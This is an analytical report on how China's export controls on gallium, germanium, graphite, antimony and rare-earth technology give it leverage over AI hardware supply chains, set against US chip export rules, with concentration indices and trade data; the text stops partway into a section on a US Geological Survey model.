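# China's leverage over AI hardware through minerals and electrical equipment

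## How AI hardware is made and who controls each stage

No single country makes AI hardware from start to finish. American companies design the most advanced chips, and firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply much of the manufacturing, memory and chipmaking machinery. China refines most of the gallium, germanium and rare earths (a group of seventeen metallic elements) that chipmakers and data centres use, and Chinese factories make much of the world's electrical equipment. In October 2022 the United States sharply tightened its limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. In 2023 China began to restrict sales of the minerals. On 30 October 2025, in Busan, South Korea, the two governments agreed a truce that suspended some controls on both sides, and they have since extended it.

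Each government wants leverage over the other, meaning the ability to change another state's decisions by withholding, or threatening to withhold, something it needs. Leverage usually comes from a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that losing them stops everything that depends on it. AI hardware has several chokepoints, and different parties control them.

### From the data centre back to the refinery

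AI data centres do their computing on accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer. In a study of supplier concentration across AI inputs, published in *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) puts the largest firm's share of accelerators at about 86 per cent. Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips. Taiwan has 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, and its main manufacturer of them is TSMC.

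An accelerator needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips, which shortens the distance data must travel. Three firms make all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The next step is advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into one working unit. TSMC also does about 90 per cent of the packaging that current accelerators require.

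Three companies sell 74 per cent of the software that engineers use to lay out chips, and five sell 70 per cent of the machinery for processing silicon wafers. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography scanners, the only machines that can print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Wachtmeister (2025), in *China's mineral export restrictions*, names the United States, the Netherlands and Japan as the main countries able to build the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States therefore needs the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments if it wants to deny those machines to anyone.

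China's share of production grows after the finished chip leaves the packaging plant. Accelerators sit on printed circuit boards, and *Chained to China*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2025 annual report to Congress, estimates that China makes roughly half of the world's boards. Optical links carry data between racks. Their lasers need compound semiconductors (materials that combine two or more elements), such as indium phosphide, and Chinese firms assemble many of the finished optical modules. China is also a very large manufacturer of the transformers, batteries and switchgear that deliver electricity to the racks. Switchgear includes the switches, breakers and fuses that route power and cut it off when there is a fault.

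Refined minerals, at the far end of the supply chain, go into power chips, lasers, optical fibre, magnets and the coatings inside chipmaking tools. According to Wachtmeister, China refines 95 per cent of the world's gallium, 92 per cent of its germanium and 91 per cent of its rare earths, and makes 93 per cent of the strongest common type of rare-earth magnet. Its dominance in rare earths owes more to its processing capacity than to its deposits. By Akimitsu's figures, China holds about half of the world's known reserves, mines 69 per cent of annual output and processes 90 per cent. Gallium has no ore of its own, so refiners recover it from the liquor left over from making alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived.

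### How American licences reach foreign factories

An export licence is government permission for a shipment, which officials can grant, delay or refuse case by case. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and handles the applications. On 7 October 2022, BIS announced licence requirements for advanced computing chips bound for China and for the equipment to make such chips there. A year later, it said the requirements were meant to restrict China's military modernisation and reduce its ability to violate human rights (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

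The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set export limits based on technical performance and Nvidia promptly designed chips to stay within them. When the first rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the company made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the connection between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS revised the limits in October 2023 to cover those chips too, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 as well, then in August approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

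The US Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory and packaging tools to its list of controlled goods in December 2024. In May 2025 it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to Chinese customers, but it withdrew that requirement in July.

These restrictions would not constrain China much if Chinese buyers could turn to suppliers in Europe or Asia, so two American rules are designed to prevent this. Both are extraterritorial controls, which require a licence for trade between two foreign countries because the goods contain the controlling state's materials or technology.

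Under one rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (April 2026 version), a product made abroad falls within US jurisdiction if controlled American parts and the software bundled with them make up more than 25 per cent of its value. The threshold is 10 per cent for a handful of destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. The rule would cover a $10 million European machine bound for China if it contained $3 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $2 million.

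BIS has removed the threshold for some of the most important equipment. A listed chipmaking tool bound for China can come under American rules if it contains a single American integrated circuit of a specified kind. BIS exempts countries that impose matching controls, which gives their governments a reason to do so. The Netherlands and Japan had already joined the American restrictions on tools in March 2023.

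The other rule, known as the foreign direct product rule, applies regardless of how much American content a good contains. A good made abroad comes under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant whose major components are direct products of that technology or software. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea rely on American tools and design software, so the rule can cover a chip with no American parts. BIS widened it in 2020 to include any firm that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In December 2024 it extended the rule to memory stacks, which are made by three companies, two of them Korean. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's guide to the change, explains that stacks made outside the United States now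 fall under American rules if they meet the product and end-user tests.

An item under US jurisdiction needs a licence only if a further rule requires one for that item, destination or customer, and firms have found gaps in these rules. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need licences, and for years it covered only the companies it named. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium with government backing. BIS did not add Honor to the list, and Honor resumed buying American technology.

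### When dependence becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the first modern theory of this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He had in mind Germany, which had used trade to put pressure on its smaller neighbours before the war. Hirschman argued that because countries differ in size and in what they trade, one partner usually needs the trade more than the other, and the partner that needs it less can use the threat of stopping it. He disagreed with Adam Smith, who had expected free trade to spread over so many small channels that no country need worry about losing one.

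*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) models the target of a threat as giving in only if it would lose less by complying than by being punished. Suppose a country's chip industry is worth 100 a year with an imported material and 60 without it. The supplier can then extract concessions worth up to 40. If the industry finds a substitute that would keep its value at 90 without the import, that limit falls to 10. In the paper's example, the threat to withhold ASML's machines from China has force only as long as China cannot buy or build something close.

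The model also implies that a government with a chokepoint can lose leverage before it makes a threat. Targets that expect the threat move production home or find other suppliers, which makes the threat less valuable.

Hirschman considered pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, examined whole networks, such as the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new member gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman call both "weaponized interdependence".

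"Weaponized Interdependence" argues that a state needs both ownership of a network's hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. On the internet, American law allowed Washington to collect information from the companies at the centre of the network, but not to force them to cut other countries off. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both collect information and cut countries off. On chips, the United States meets the two conditions fairly well. It has firms or indispensable parts at most stages, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the power to stop shipments.

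Chinese minerals are a less obvious fit. Farrell and Newman say in a footnote that their theory probably doesn't cover trade in commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. Copper is a fair example, since no country mines more than a quarter of it. Gallium is also a commodity, but almost all of it comes from plants under one government, so the exception hardly applies. Cutting off gallium works much as Hirschman described, because buyers lack another seller. For a long time, China did not have the second condition, the legal machinery.

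### Measuring how few suppliers there are

Hirschman's book also contained an early form of what economists now call the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the standard measure of concentration in a market. The recipe is short: take each supplier's percentage share, square it, and add up the squares. High-bandwidth memory has three makers, the largest with about 57 per cent. If the other two have 22 and 21 per cent, the sum is

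57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174,

which is the figure Akimitsu reports. A single supplier with the whole market scores 10,000, the maximum, and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, about 2.4 for memory. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Akimitsu applied the index to the whole chain, using figures available in July 2026.

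| Stage | Largest supplier or suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | three firms, 63% together | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | three firms, 74% together | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | one firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Tungsten production | China, 79% | 6,242 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
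| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |

Concentration is lowest in the businesses that customers deal with directly and much higher in the materials and machines those businesses depend on. Each side controls some stages where concentration is near the maximum, which is the simplest reason to think that each can hurt the other.

The table does not rank leverage, because market share doesn't show which government can stop supply. Packaging and rare-earth processing have the same score, but the packaging score counts companies and the rare-earth score counts countries. China has more than one rare-earth processor. They count as a single supplier here because the Chinese government can stop them all. ASML is the only supplier in its market, but it is under the Dutch government's authority, and the US government influences it through American components and diplomacy.

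The concentration index also doesn't measure how much the order would hurt. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists six conditions that make a country vulnerable, and concentration directly affects only two: heavy dependence on one source and a lack of other sellers. The other four are the lack of a substitute, the importance of the industry that needs the product, the time it takes to expand production elsewhere, and difficulty in holding stocks. A metal that a factory can store for two years gives its supplier less leverage than one that runs out in a month, regardless of how concentrated the supply is.

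Akimitsu deals with price separately. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip. If a material makes up a thousandth of a product's cost, a tenfold increase in its price adds less than one per cent to that cost. Chipmakers could pay that without much trouble, but they could not make the product without the metal. A supplier that wants leverage therefore has to be able to stop shipments, not just raise prices.

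The numbers vary in quality. The gallium figure comes from official estimates by the US Geological Survey, while those for memory and packaging come from market-research firms. Akimitsu's 99 per cent for gallium covers only the primary, low-purity metal, which may partly explain the gap with Wachtmeister's 95 per cent. A difference of that size hardly affects the argument about leverage.

### China's means before 2023

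China demonstrated its leverage in rare earths long before it wrote rules for using it. In 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with a Japanese coast guard ship near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. Shipments of rare earths from China to Japan then stopped for a time, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Japan, which relied on China for more than 90 per cent of its rare earth imports, released the captain.

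It is still disputed whether this was an embargo. China never announced one, and without a published order it is hard to distinguish a decision in Beijing from delays at the ports. It is also hard to say how much the interruption in metal shipments contributed to the captain's release, because Japan was under diplomatic pressure at the same time. The episode is therefore only weak evidence of China's leverage.

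Its effects on both countries are easier to trace. Japan put together a package of 100 billion yen (about $1.2 billion) for mines abroad, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. This is the preparation that Clayton and colleagues describe, and it is slow. Japan's government took the danger seriously, but by 2025, after fifteen years, it had reduced the country's dependence on China only to 60 per cent of supply.

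The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export quotas on rare earths at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against China. Smugglers had also been moving rare earths out of the country despite the government's efforts to control exports. Over the following years, the authorities cut the number of producers from more than 100 to six, and a merger in 2021 created the state-owned China Rare Earth Group. With only a few large companies to supervise, the government can enforce restrictions that illegal miners would once have undermined.

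China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020 and brought scattered rules into one system. It provides for a catalogue of dual-use items (goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses), export licences, and certificates in which foreign buyers state who will use the goods and for what. It also contains provisions on trade outside China's borders. The Commission finds that the system resembles the American one in many ways, but that it does not rest on lists agreed with other countries and that Beijing deliberately keeps its workings opaque. Because applicants must disclose where the material is going, a ministry that reads enough applications can map which foreign factories depend on it, much as Farrell and Newman describe in their account of the panopticon effect.

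Xi Jinping had set out the purpose in a speech that same year. He called on China to "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies, and he named electric power equipment among the industries in which it should extend its lead. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which issues the licences, first applied the new law to minerals for advanced chips in July 2023, nine months after the American controls.

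## 2023: Chinese licences for gallium and germanium

The two metals that MOFCOM chose in July 2023 trade in such small quantities that one government can cause a shortage by holding back a few lorry loads. World production that year was about 633 tonnes of primary gallium and between 100 and 200 tonnes of germanium. By comparison, the world uses nearly 26 million tonnes of copper a year.

### By-products of aluminium and zinc

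Neither metal is scarce in the ground. A tonne of bauxite, the main ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium on average. The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates in its annual summary *Gallium* (Dair, 2025) that the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of the metal, of which less than a tenth is potentially recoverable. Even 5 per cent of a million tonnes would last almost eighty years at the 2023 rate of production.

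Companies mine bauxite for its aluminium, as a tonne contains only about 50 grams of gallium. Alumina refineries dissolve the ore in hot caustic soda, and a little gallium dissolves with the aluminium. The refinery crystallises the alumina out and reuses the liquor, so gallium builds up in it. The plant then runs the liquor through a resin that binds gallium, strips the gallium off and purifies it. Only a company with an alumina refinery, or access to one, can do this on a large scale. Gallium earns it very little compared with aluminium, so a higher gallium price doesn't lead refineries to process more bauxite. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimates that a 10 per cent rise in price increases gallium supply by only about 4 per cent in the short run.

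China had the refineries needed to produce gallium. Its aluminium output grew from 4.2 million tonnes in 2000 to 40.2 million in 2022, about 59 per cent of the world total. *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2023) reports that the government also required aluminium producers to build gallium extraction capacity. Chinese output of low-purity gallium rose from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 tonnes in 2015. The resulting glut drove out the Kazakh, Hungarian and German producers between 2013 and 2016. The United States had made no primary gallium since 1987.

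Refiners recover germanium from the residues of zinc refining and the ash of certain coals. They leach the germanium out, treat the concentrate with chlorine and distil it into germanium tetrachloride, a colourless liquid that makers of optical fibre can use directly. Further steps turn it into an oxide powder, then metal, then single crystals. *Germanium*, the USGS yearbook chapter for 2023 (Tolcin, 2026), describes two large Chinese producers, one working mainly from zinc ores in Yunnan province and the other from a coal deposit there.

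China's hold on germanium is weaker than on gallium, though it is hard to say by how much. Wachtmeister's figure of 92 per cent of refining is at the high end of estimates. Blackwood and DeFilippo (2024), in *Germanium and Gallium*, a briefing from the US International Trade Commission, put China's share of production at around 60 per cent, and Tolcin found the available data too poor for a reliable world total. Belgium, Canada and Russia also produce the metal, and the Canadian plant uses zinc concentrate from Alaska. In September 2022 the US defence stockpile held about 14 tonnes of germanium metal but no gallium.

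### What the two metals do in AI hardware

Gallium and germanium matter more in the equipment that supplies an accelerator's electricity and carries its data than in its logic chip, which is mainly silicon.

Electricity enters a data centre at thousands of volts, but a processor runs on about one. Converters lower the voltage in stages, switching the current on and off very rapidly and losing some of the energy as heat. Gallium nitride transistors switch faster than silicon ones and withstand higher voltages, so engineers can use them to build smaller converters that waste less energy. A data centre could run on silicon converters instead, but it would need more space and more cooling.

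Gallium arsenide, another compound semiconductor, emits light efficiently when current flows through it, unlike silicon. Manufacturers use it for the lasers in many short optical links between servers, and use a related compound, indium gallium arsenide, for detectors that turn the light back into current. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some infrared lasers, but only at certain wavelengths.

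Germanium's main role is in the fibre itself. Light stays inside an optical fibre because the glass in the core has a higher refractive index than the glass around it, meaning it slows light more. Fibre makers create this difference by adding a small amount of germanium to the silica of the core. Chipmakers also mix germanium into silicon. Silicon-germanium is good for the fast circuits that drive optical links, and manufacturers of advanced logic chips put thin layers of it in some transistors, so small quantities of germanium end up in the processor.

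A shortage of gallium would therefore affect power supplies and optical links well before it reduced the output of processors. Defence buyers, rather than AI companies, have the least choice. Modern military radars each use thousands of gallium-based chips, and Dair notes that many defence applications have no effective substitute.

### The licensing rule

MOFCOM and China's customs administration published the rule on 3 July 2023, with effect from 1 August. Their stated reason was to safeguard national security and interests. China's Ministry of Commerce (2023), in *关于对镓、锗相关物项实施出口管制的公告* (an announcement on export controls for gallium and germanium items), listed fourteen items that exporters could no longer ship without a licence:

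- for gallium, the metal and seven compounds: gallium nitride, oxide, phosphide, arsenide, selenide and antimonide, and indium gallium arsenide;
- for germanium, the metal, purified ingots, wafers for growing crystal layers, the dioxide, the tetrachloride, and zinc germanium phosphide.

Many entries covered wafers, powder and scrap as well as bulk material. Finished chips, lasers and fibre were not on the list, so foreign buyers could still order Chinese products containing gallium.

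Exporters applied through the provincial commerce office. They had to submit the sales contract, a technical description or test report, proof of the end user and end use, information about the importer and the end user, and identity documents for the applicant's managers. MOFCOM had to decide within a legal time limit, and cases with a major effect on national security went to the State Council, China's cabinet. Customs released the goods only when the exporter presented the licence.

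Governments commonly ask for such documents when they license dual-use goods, but China's choice of goods was less usual. *中国商務部によるガリウム及びゲルマニウム関連品目の輸出規制について* (CISTEC, 2023), a Japanese export-control centre's analysis of the rule, compares China's list with that of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement is a group of states, including the United States and Japan, that agree which dual-use goods to control. The Chinese list was generally broader. For example, one Wassenaar entry covers gallium nitride substrates only if their electrical resistivity exceeds a set value, whereas the Chinese entry covers gallium nitride in any form. The Wassenaar list does not include raw gallium or germanium metal. The Chinese government was controlling an industry's raw materials as well as the specialised materials that matter most to weapons makers.

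According to *Germanium*, an earlier USGS summary (Tolcin, 2024), exporters needed a licence for each shipment. Each application added to MOFCOM's information about which foreign factories depended on Chinese metal. The end-use requirement also hindered stockpiling, even when MOFCOM approved the applications, though this effect drew less notice. A trader who wants to store metal and sell it later cannot say who will use it. Dair reports that buyers outside China found it hard to rebuild their stocks because every export needed a committed end use.

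### Shipments and prices

Buyers used the four weeks' notice to stock up. China exported 7.58 tonnes of gallium products in July, nearly five times the June figure, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times. In August it exported no gallium or germanium. On 21 September a MOFCOM spokesman announced that some companies had received licences (Xinhua, *China approves certain export applications for gallium, germanium*, 2023), and trade slowly resumed. According to Blackwood and DeFilippo, China exported 227 kilograms of gallium in October, compared with 6,876 in July.

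| Month, 2023 | Germanium metal exported from China (kg) |
|---|---|
| August | 0 |
| September | 1 |
| October | 648 |
| November | 721 |
| December | 3,400 |

These figures come from Tolcin, who describes the December quantity as comparatively normal. Over the whole year germanium exports fell by only 10 per cent, to 39.4 tonnes, because exporters had shipped almost 35 tonnes before the rule took effect. Part of the gap in the autumn arose because producers were waiting for permits. The MMTA, a metals trade body, put this delay at roughly six weeks in *China brings in Ga, Ge export permitting*.

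MOFCOM maintained that the rule was not aimed at any country, and Chinese exporters resumed shipments to Japan and Germany within months. But Wachtmeister's analysis of Chinese customs data shows no exports of either metal to the United States or the Netherlands from the day the rule took effect, though China had announced no ban. A queue for licences does not explain this difference between destinations. Before August, most of China's unwrought gallium exports had gone to the Netherlands, and the United States had been a major buyer of its germanium.

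Some of this has innocent explanations. The Netherlands is a trading hub, and traders there may have been unable to name an end user. The United States was not a steady direct customer for Chinese gallium. Its imports of the metal fell by 82 per cent in 2019, most likely because of American tariffs, according to Jaskula (2024) in *Gallium*. The halt in germanium exports to the United States is harder to explain this way. The country took 15 per cent of China's germanium exports in 2023, all of it before August, and its makers of lenses, fibre and solar cells could have stated an end use as easily as German ones. The trade stopped completely without MOFCOM having to publish or defend a ban. Public data do not show whether MOFCOM refused the suppliers' applications, left them unanswered or discouraged exporters from applying.

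Prices split as well. Gallium in Rotterdam rose by more than 43 per cent within a month of the announcement, according to CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By October the rise outside China had reached 68 per cent by Blackwood and DeFilippo's account, against 18 per cent inside it. By early 2024 gallium cost nearly twice as much abroad as in China. Germanium moved less, and its average European price for 2023 was only 8 per cent above that of 2022. (The steepest increases in both metals came later.)

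Wachtmeister finds the gap in gallium prices hard to explain fully, since almost all the metal comes from China. Stocks already abroad probably formed a small separate market, in which Western buyers paid extra for metal that needed no Chinese licence. Chinese manufacturers gained from the price gap, whether or not Beijing planned it, because they could buy gallium more cheaply than their foreign competitors.

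Even so, American factories did not run out of either metal. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) reports that the US imported 11.4 tonnes of gallium metal in both 2022 and 2023, and that American users held more of it at the end of 2023 than a year before. Imports of germanium metal rose from 14 to 22 tonnes, mostly because Germany supplied 5.5 more tonnes of powder. American buyers were getting the metals through third countries or had bought early.

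US imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 424 tonnes in 2022 to 163 tonnes in 2023. The licensing rule covered these wafers, but it can't be the main cause. At the 2022 pace, the United States would have imported about 247 tonnes by the end of July, so the decline must have begun before the rule took effect in August.

### What a complete cut-off would have cost

The USGS study modelled what would happen if China stopped all exports of the two metals for a year. It started from China's 2022 net exports of 159 tonnes of gallium, out of world production of 638 tonnes, and 35 tonnes of germanium, out of 210. It then allowed for stocks, spare capacity elsewhere and buyers' response to higher prices.

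The study puts the price elasticity of demand for gallium at −0.53, so the quantity bought is proportional to the price raised to the power −0.53. In the model, a complete cut-off makes gallium about 2.58 times as expensive outside China. Since 2.58 to the power −0.53 is about 0.605, the quantity bought falls by 39.5 per cent. For germanium, the price rises by 26 per cent and the quantity falls by only 5.5 per cent, because other countries produce more of it and hold larger stocks. Stocks alone could offset the loss of up to 58 per cent of China's germanium exports.

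The resulting loss to the American economy is $3.1 billion for gallium (range: $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion) and $0.4 billion for germanium. Higher prices account for 6 per cent of the gallium loss. Almost all the rest comes from goods that manufacturers could not make.

By August 2023, Funaiole and colleagues had cited a 2022 USGS analysis in which losing 30 per cent of gallium supply cost the United States $602 billion, or 2.1 per cent of its GDP. The 2024 figure for a total loss of Chinese exports is about 0.013 per cent of GDP. Much of the difference probably comes from the older method's assumption that if an industry used a mineral, all of its output needed that mineral, so a lack of gallium would halt silicon chip production too. The newer model limits the direct damage to products that contain gallium, which is much closer to how factories work. It still leaves out some harms, such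 as the military effects of a delayed radar, which GDP measures poorly, but it suggests that a loss of Chinese gallium would hurt particular industries and do little damage to the American economy as a whole.

### Graphite and magnet technology

On 17 October 2023 BIS tightened its rules on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Three days later MOFCOM announced that graphite exports would need licences from 1 December. The rule covered natural and synthetic graphite, including the rounded particles that battery makers use for anodes, the electrodes that hold lithium when a battery is charged. Chipmakers also use some graphite, but it matters to data centres mainly because of batteries.

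China makes 99 per cent of the world's spherical graphite, so its licensing rule could have done severe damage, but it did not. Foreign buyers stocked up in November, and after a short dip, shipments of several types returned to about their earlier level by the middle of 2024. Americans kept receiving the battery grades, but exports of natural graphite to India, previously a large customer, stopped. The graphite and gallium rules were similar on paper, and China had hardly any competition in either material, yet MOFCOM allowed most graphite exports and held back much of the gallium. How much a Chinese licensing rule restricts exports depends on how officials handle applications, which outsiders can learn only from months of trade data.

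The three-day interval suggests that China was replying to the American rules, though officials may well have prepared the measure beforehand. Wachtmeister thinks the measure could also have been partly a warning to the European Union, which was investigating Chinese subsidies for electric cars.

On 21 December China banned exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets, having already banned exports of the technology for extracting and separating rare earths. It did so through its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, which falls under the Foreign Trade Law. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm's review of the year, distinguishes controls under that law from those under the newer Export Control Law, such as the gallium licences. CISTEC had noted a draft addition of rare-earth technology to the catalogue at the end of December 2022, so the ban took longer to prepare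 than the graphite rule.

The ban took no magnets off the market, but it made it harder for anyone else to start producing them, because companies in Europe or America could no longer buy Chinese production methods. In the terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, the mineral licences used leverage that China already had, and the technology ban protected that leverage against the search for substitutes that such licences provoke.

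### Warning, retaliation or information-gathering

Most foreign observers saw the July rule as a response to the chip controls. The law firm Winston & Strawn wrote within a week, in *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023), that the rule "appears calculated to respond" to them, and Chinese state media presented it the same way. Funaiole and colleagues called it "a shot across the bow", meant mainly to show that China could do more. Others thought Beijing wanted a bargaining chip, or noted that MOFCOM would learn a lot about foreign supply chains from the licence applications.

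A sales director at a Chinese metals company told MMTA that China's permits were no different from those Canada had asked for on cadmium or tellurium in 2021. In China Daily's *Export curbs imposed on gallium and germanium*, the head of a Chinese chip-research firm defended the controls by pointing to the materials' military uses. The materials do have such uses, and the United States had itself placed export controls on gallium oxide in 2022 because of its military value.

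Trade data show that China cut off the United States and the Netherlands completely while approving shipments to Germany, which would not be expected of an ordinary non-proliferation system. The United States and the Netherlands had both restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, so the pattern is consistent with retaliation. Japan fits this explanation less well, because it had also restricted equipment but continued to receive both metals. One possible reason is that China needed Japanese products in return. Chinese geologists had warned in 2022 that their country depended on Japan and the United States for high-end gallium products.

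MOFCOM's restraint suggests that it meant the controls as a warning. It gave buyers a month to stockpile and began with metals whose loss would cost the American economy little, which a government seeking to do as much harm as possible would not have done. CSIS argues that gallium suited the purpose because it let China threaten defence production abroad without much damage to its own economy. Whether MOFCOM also wanted to gather information is harder to judge. The rule certainly produced information, but nothing public from 2023 shows what MOFCOM did with it, and a dual-use licensing system would collect most of it anyway, so it was probably a useful extra.

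The evidence therefore suggests that China meant the licences as a limited retaliation and a warning. Wachtmeister infers that their main purpose was to deter further American controls. If so, they failed in 2023, because BIS tightened its chip rules eleven weeks after the licences took effect.

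## 2024: The ban on sales to the United States

Chinese customs records show no gallium or germanium metal going to the United States after August 2023, although no published rule forbade the trade until MOFCOM issued one in December 2024. The rule also covered antimony, which had required an export licence since that autumn, and forbade companies anywhere in the world to resell the goods to Americans.

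### Licences for antimony

On 15 August 2024 MOFCOM and the customs administration announced that exporters of antimony would need licences from 15 September. Antimony is a brittle, silvery metal. Plastics makers use its oxide in flame retardants, and makers of batteries and ammunition add the metal to lead to harden it. Lead alloys and ammunition take 40 per cent of the antimony used in the United States, according to the USGS summary *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026). AI data centres need it mostly in supporting equipment, namely the flame-retardant plastic around cables and the lead-acid batteries that some keep for backup power.

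The rule covered antimony ores, metal and compounds, as well as superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, which factories use to cut and grind things too hard for steel tools. *Export Controls on Antimony and Other Items* (2025), a summary by the International Energy Agency, lists the six-sided presses used to make synthetic diamond among the controlled goods. Exporters had to apply through provincial commerce offices with much the same documents as for gallium.

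A MOFCOM spokesperson called such controls "an internationally accepted practice", Global Times reported. The ministry also cited China's non-proliferation obligations, which it had not done for gallium. This reason is fairly plausible because antimony has military uses. Wachtmeister's timeline of the main measures has no new American chip rule in the ten months before the announcement, so the evidence that China was retaliating is weaker than it was for graphite.

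China controls less of the world's antimony supply than of its gallium supply. Wachtmeister puts its share at 48 per cent of mining and 63 per cent of refining, and according to Klochko, Russia and China each mined about 40,000 tonnes in 2024. Even so, Chinese exports of the raw metal nearly stopped once the rule took effect, and exports of antimony oxide to the United States fell to zero. The average monthly price nearly doubled, from $9.80 a pound in August to $18.10 in December. Prices had been rising before the announcement, possibly because traders expected it.

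### Announcement No. 46

On 2 December 2024 BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, and put 140 more companies on the Entity List or extended its reach to them. MOFCOM replied the next day with Announcement No. 46, so Chinese officials must have had most of the text ready.

The announcement is less than a page long. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives its two operative clauses:

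1. Exporters may not send any dual-use item to American military users, or for military use.
2. China will "in principle" not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States, and will check the end users and end uses of graphite more strictly.

The military clause covers every dual-use item, but only for some customers. The materials clause applies to all American buyers of a few materials, so a maker of optical fibre lost its access to Chinese germanium just as a maker of missile sensors did. The words "in principle" leave MOFCOM free to approve exceptions. The announcement does not define a military user, so a chipmaker with some defence contracts was unsure whether it counted as one.

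The ban also covered resale. Any organisation or individual, in any country, that passed restricted goods of Chinese origin to an American buyer was liable under Chinese law. The information company Thomson Reuters noted that Chinese export rules had not contained such a broad ban on re-export before. The ban was still narrower than the American rules on foreign products, because it applied to the Chinese goods themselves. A Japanese firm could not forward Chinese gallium to Texas, but the wording apparently allowed it to make a laser from that gallium and sell the laser there.

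Announcement No. 46 took effect on the day it was published, whereas the earlier licensing rules had given buyers about a month to stock up. This made little difference for most of the metals, because direct shipments had already stopped and the main new element was the resale ban. Gallium arsenide wafers were an exception. According to *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026), China's share of American wafer imports jumped from under 1 per cent to over 79 per cent in November 2024, then fell back straight afterwards. American buyers may have been stocking up in anticipation of restrictions, though a single large shipment could also explain the jump. Imports of Chinese wafers did not stop altogether until April 2025.

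MOFCOM suspended the materials clause in November 2025. The suspension is now due to end on 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The military clause has stayed in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

### Why a cheap metal can matter

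The United States spends very little on gallium. Schnebele estimates that the country imported $15 million worth of the metal in 2025, along with $120 million worth of gallium arsenide wafers. If both had doubled in price, the whole economy would have paid an extra $135 million.

Akimitsu puts the link between an input's price and a product's cost in a formula. Let *C* be the cost of making a product, *p* the price of one input, and θ the share of the cost that goes on that input. Then

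∂ln *C* / ∂ln *p* = θ.

In words, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent.

A manufacturer can lose far more from a cut in its gallium supply than from a rise in the price. In an illustrative case, a power converter costs $200 to make, sells for $220 and contains 5 cents' worth of gallium, or 0.025 per cent of the cost. If gallium becomes ten times as expensive, the converter costs $200.45 to make and the manufacturer still earns $19.55. If no gallium arrives, the manufacturer loses the whole sale, and a customer who needs the converter to finish a $30,000 server has to wait. Silicon converters can replace gallium nitride ones in many designs, so the lasting damage would often be the cost of a redesign. Until the redesign is ready, the loss depends on the value of the equipment that the manufacturer cannot finish.

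The same arithmetic makes an export ban hard to enforce. The converter maker could pay about 400 times the old price for gallium before losing money on a sale. Buyers like this can offer middlemen such a large premium that some will take the legal risk.

### The US Geological Survey's model

In November 2024, a few weeks before the ban, USGS published its model of a Chinese cut-off, with estimated losses of $3.1 billion for gallium and $0.4 billion for germanium. How USGS calculated those figures helps to explain why events turned out differently.

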